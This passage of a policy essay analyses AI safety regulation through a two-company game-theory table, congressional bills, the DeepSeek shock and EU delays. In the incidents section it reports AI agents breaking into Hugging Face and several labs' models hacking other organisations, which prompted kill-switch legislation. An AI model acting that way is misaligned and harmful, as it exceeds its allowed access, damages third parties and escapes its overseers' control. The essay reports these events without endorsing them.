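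The example assumes that the other companies still count A after it has stalled, but they might not. A company worried about losing customers to careless rivals has little reason to be reassured by A's caution if A no longer competes for those customers. If the others ignore A, the result for them is the same as if it had withdrawn. Amodei writes that the "race to the top" still works for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. That is plausible for recruitment, since a researcher may choose a smaller laboratory because of its principles, but less so if the laboratory has lost many of its customers and has little money for hiring.

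A stalled laboratory would also be under more pressure to withdraw from its commitments, because it would need to catch up and new investors might demand looser rules. If it withdrew, it would probably say that it could no longer compete while remaining cautious. Its rivals would then have one fewer careful competitor and a reason to withdraw too.

Real companies don't publish such numbers, and they can weaken a promise gradually instead of dropping it. They care about which rivals are committed as well as how many. A promise from Google might reassure OpenAI more than promises from two smaller companies.

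### What keeps a promise in place

A developer may also keep a promise for reasons that have little to do with its rivals. If customers pay for a precaution, the developer would be foolish to drop it just because a competitor had. But customers do little to protect precautions that mostly benefit other people.

Employees can embarrass a company that breaks its promises. Anthropic's current policy requires it to show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and let staff report violations anonymously. It also can't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Some employees joined because of the company's promises and might leave if it broke them. But employees of a stalled company may own shares in it and want it to speed up. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power against the board that was meant to put the mission first.

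Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California also requires them to follow what they publish. A company can still weaken its framework or abandon promises in it, but not in secret, because it has to publish the new version and justify the change.

Liability for accidents could do more, because it doesn't disappear when rivals become careless. A company that drops a safeguard might argue in court that nobody else in the industry uses it either, but American judges only take such customs into account and needn't accept them as a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug owners supplied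 radios at the time. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants to keep existing civil liability rules, so a company could have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness even if it had complied with every AI regulation. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst disasters these policies are meant to prevent.

Fear of another incident seems to have been the strongest of these forces in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September without waiting for its competitors, and Google announced Gemini 4 within days. Anews reports that two months later OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from that pause as a reason for common standards.

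## Whether costly caution argues for regulation or against it

OpenAI cited its September pause in support of common standards, but an opponent of regulation could cite it as a warning that mandatory rules would slow every American developer. Both would agree that caution is a burden, yet they want opposite policies. If caution fails because rivals skip it, a rule that binds all of them removes the disadvantage. But a rule slows every company it covers and helps those it doesn't if caution is a burden even when everyone practises it.

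### Two companies and a penalty

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to be careful. The table gives one company's yearly profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | 3 |
| Company is careless | 11 | 5 |

If its rival is careful, a company earns 11 by being careless and 8 by being careful. If its rival is careless, it earns 5 by being careless and 3 by being careful. Each company earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and earn 5, although each would earn 8 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

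A mutual promise wouldn't solve the problem, because each company could still earn 3 more by breaking it. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may also discourage them from making such a promise. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

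If a government fines careless companies 4, a careless company earns 7 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one. Being careful earns more in both cases, so both companies choose it, earn 8 each and never pay the fine. Any fine above 3 would work, since 3 is the most a company can gain from carelessness.

The fines that Congress has discussed look small by this standard. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company that skipped a six-week safety delay would owe at most $42 million for one violation lasting the whole six weeks. Anthropic took in an average of about $7.8 billion every six weeks in the third quarter, so a company of its size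 would recover the fine if skipping the delay raised that revenue by a little over half a percent.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, contains a stronger threat, since it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar point about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator who can only report carelessness changes the figures in the table very little, unless customers or investors punish the company for it.

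How a stall should affect the case for a rule depends on which of these figures it changes. If it convinces people that a company that is careful alone earns 1 instead of 3, two careful companies would still earn 8 each and two careless ones 5. A rule would therefore be worth as much to the pair as before, though the fine would have to exceed 4. A company that was already being careful alone would gain 7 from the rule instead of 5. If people instead conclude that caution costs every careful company 4 more than they had thought, whatever its rival does, two careful companies would earn only 4 each. They would earn 5 each by both being careless, so both would oppose the rule. A government might still want it, because the table leaves out the harm an accident does to everyone else.

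A safety lab's failure shows only how a careful company fares against careless rivals. Common rules would require those rivals to be careful too, so people who cite the failure as evidence against such rules are guessing at what two careful companies would earn.

### A competitor beyond the rule's reach

Suppose one of the two companies is in a country that the rule doesn't cover. It pays no fine, so it stays careless. The company at home now earns 3 if it is careful and 1 if it is careless and pays the fine. It chooses care and earns 3, instead of the 5 it would have earned without the rule, while the foreign company's profit rises from 5 to 11. The argument from foreign competition is that the rule has hurt the company it could influence and left the other as careless as before.

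American officials describe even higher stakes. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If they are right, the foreign company gains far more than 11, and the company at home loses nearly everything.

The two companies in the example are equally capable, which overstates the current danger. According to ABC News, Amodei said the leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 60- to 90-day waiting period he wants the law to require would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if it stopped all progress, and much less in practice. But the losses could add up if the wait applied to every new generation of models.

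Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three export control bills, and lawmakers spent November trying to attach versions of them to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both backed adding chip restrictions. A foreign company with fewer chips would presumably gain less from being careless.

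The New Indian Express doubts that this would be enough, citing a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard hurries to catch up. Under the model, this situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The article objects that Amodei's September essay devoted three paragraphs to chips and only one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing, though in November he praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China.

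A treaty would also be hard to verify. Satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War arms agreements, as The New Indian Express points out, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

A government can influence foreign companies by controlling who sells in its market. Suppose 6 of the foreign company's 11 comes from customers in the regulated country, and it would lose those sales by being careless. It would then earn 5 by being careless and 8 by being careful. The European Union's AI Act uses this kind of leverage, since it covers systems sold in the EU wherever their makers are based. Such leverage would work poorly against a Chinese developer with few customers in the West, or one whose models people can download and run on their own computers.

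### The case for binding rules

Amodei's November proposals amount to the penalty in the example, and the main threat is the government's power to stop a model. He wants a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development. He wants the government to be able to block a release, or even internal training, if it poses "an unacceptable risk to the public", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). States could set stricter rules in most areas.

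He bases his argument on competition. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In September he had preferred regulation to voluntary pacing because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules that month, Reuters reported on 9 September.

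Anthropic used to ask for less regulation, backing transparency laws in several states, but in June 2026 it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei's main evidence was Mythos Preview, which had shown how dangerous a frontier model could be to banks, infrastructure and national security. Anthropic therefore changed its position because of a model's capabilities, while the company was growing very fast. If its growth stalled, it could also argue for the same law on the grounds that voluntary caution doesn't survive competition.

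### The case against

Trump rejected the September appeals within two days. WLRN reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On this view, a common rule would spread the damage from one careful company to the whole industry while China carried on.

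Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed an industry-wide slowdown for nearly the opposite reason. In September he implied that it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies can delay releases voluntarily and stay competitive, they don't need a rule to protect them from less careful rivals. If investigators traced a lab's stall to a safety delay, that would undermine this argument but strengthen Trump's warning that caution is ruinous. An opponent of regulation who uses both arguments would then have to give one up.

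Other critics think Anthropic wants protection from competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the embedded evaluators a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a company that has already accepted a restriction gains an advantage when the state imposes it on everyone else. The article borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed the legal competition. Il Foglio argues that Amodei plays both roles.

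The two-company example supports part of this charge. A company that is already careful while its rival is careless earns 3. The rule raises its profit to 8 and cuts its rival's from 11 to 8, so it has a strong financial reason to ask for the rule. But it would have the same financial reason even if it cared only about safety, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is a good one. The source of the extra profit matters more. Customers need not be worse off if two careful companies earn more by having fewer accidents and wasting less money racing each other. But if the extra profit comes from customers paying higher prices and having fewer suppliers to choose from, the critics are right to call it a cartel.

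The American Conservative expects that new companies would struggle to afford compliance with the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that no generic drug can pass. Its particular concern is open-source models, and a power to withdraw dangerous models would indeed be awkward for their developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

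Anthropic's framework exempts most small companies. According to The Decoder, it would apply only to developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A post in The Code/X Archive, written from Anthropic's perspective, says the company also wants to test frontier models more strictly than others and limit the pace of the best models without restricting those that are catching up. Such a rule would hurt the leaders and help challengers, including developers of open models.

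This defence depends on Anthropic being a leader. If it stalled, a limit on the best models would slow the companies that had overtaken it and give it time to catch up. Legislators would then have more reason to suspect Amodei's motives, even if his proposals were the same.

The American Conservative also argues that evaluators are too close to Anthropic. It says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Those ties are a reason for the government to choose or license the evaluators, which would require more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, combines the two positions. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

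### What DeepSeek changed

The closest precedent for a competitive shock is the Chinese developer DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed almost as well as the best American reasoning models at a much lower price. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" for American industry.

Two weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told governments that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. That same week, the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI.

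Much of this had started before the market reacted to DeepSeek's R1. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety a week earlier, on the day R1 came out. In 2024, France had already chosen the word "action" for the summit, and the liability proposal had been stuck for years. DeepSeek probably made it easier to argue against safety rules, but most of the people who did so in Paris already held that view.

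Governments also drew other lessons from DeepSeek. The clearest new restrictions after its success were on DeepSeek itself. Italy blocked its app over data protection, and Australia banned it from government devices. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important.

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek had shown how narrow the American lead was, and asked for federal protection from the growing number of state AI bills. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and supporters cited competition with China. In July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove that provision. Competition with China did not outweigh senators' many other concerns, which included child safety and states' rights.

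### Europe's delay and the American state laws

The European Union has delayed its strictest duties under its AI law, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and the start for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

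Fear of falling behind was one cause of the postponement. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had criticised the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024, and in July 2025 more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, and a government with no worries about competition might have postponed the duties for that reason alone. The amendment also tightened some rules by adding bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

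People who blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in AI had to separate its effects from those of other causes, as does anyone explaining why a developer stalled. European developers were already behind American ones when the AI Act came into force in August 2024, and they had less capital and computing power. The Act could have discouraged investment before then, but it can hardly explain the whole gap.

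American states moved toward regulation instead. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024, four months before the DeepSeek shock, and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. By June 2026 Anthropic had also backed a transparency measure in Illinois, SB 315, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek's success did not stop California from legislating, though competitive fears may have helped keep the law modest. Mowshowitz also doubts that SB 53 achieves much, and complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with it and keeps another as its real policy.

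### Incidents, arguments and votes

Accidents have affected legislation more visibly than competitive shocks have. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. In September, two other members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act and cited the incident as a reason. By the end of that month, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

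But none of these bills had become law by early December. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled because Republicans followed Trump's lead. Two weeks after his "hoax" remark, Trump did sign the voluntary White House accord, which required no vote. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

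The November elections probably changed the prospects for a law more than any of the arguments did. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That figure overstates the demand for safety rules, because many people object to data centres over noise or electricity bills.

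Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law must still survive a presidential veto. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and hopes the threat of a veto will lead to light regulation. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all the Democrats voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

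The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws and adds disclosure rules for AI that improves AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. If Trahan succeeds in making the bill stricter, it may lose the Republican votes that could make it law.

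Most members of Congress could cite a stall at Anthropic in support of the position they already hold. Supporters of a law would say that a careful company can't survive on its own, and opponents would say that Congress should not impose the same fate on every American developer. The stall could matter more to the few Republicans who worry about AI but haven't decided whether regulating it would hurt the country too much. They would probably care who had overtaken Anthropic. If it was OpenAI or Google, a national law could cover that company too, but if it was a Chinese company, the foreign-competition argument against regulation would be much stronger.

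The executive branch could respond faster than Congress. The Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's models in June and lifted them 18 days later, without a new law. An administration that believed caution had ruined an American company could relax its own testing requirements just as quickly.

### When the true cause would matter

The right response to a stall depends on what caused it.

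| True cause | What it would mean for a common rule |
|---|---|
| Late chips or a failed training run | Almost nothing |
| Less careful domestic rivals took its customers | A rule could remove the disadvantage |
| Customers disliked the safeguards | Every company under the rule would bear some of the cost |
| A less careful foreign company took its customers | A national rule could make the loss worse |
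| Its precautions were expensive and prevented little | Legislators should require different precautions |

In the first weeks, however, politicians would respond to whatever explanation they heard. Much of the alarm about DeepSeek came from a claim that it had trained a model for $5.6 million. DeepSeek had disclosed in its technical report a month earlier that this figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, but the disclosure did not prevent the panic. SemiAnalysis estimated within days of the market fall that the company had spent well over $500 million on chips.

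Better evidence could arrive over the following months. Anthropic is now listed and must explain its results to shareholders every quarter. Democrats have promised investigations of AI companies, and a committee can demand internal documents that outside analysts would not see. Under the June draft, licensed auditors with full access to a company's records would check every six months whether it was following its safety plan. Their reports could show how long each safety review took, but auditors checking compliance might have no reason to ask why customers left.

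The effect of this evidence would depend on what governments had already done. A speech or a postponed hearing is easy to reverse, but a three-year freeze on state laws is harder to undo. Even if investigators found within six months that a chip shortage had caused the stall, states would have to wait for the freeze to expire unless Congress could pass a repeal. The audits in the June draft would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. At that point the companies that opposed the audits would surely bring up the stall, and legislators could check what the auditors had found.

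Evidence can also arrive too late to affect the decision to regulate. Carmakers believed for a decade that safety doesn't sell, and Congress passed the 1966 car safety law without settling whether they were right. A government that decides the public needs protection can require it even if customers won't pay for it. Knowing why a lab stalled would still help legislators estimate what the protection would cost and choose among a rule about safeguards, a limit on the pace of development, and an agreement with China.
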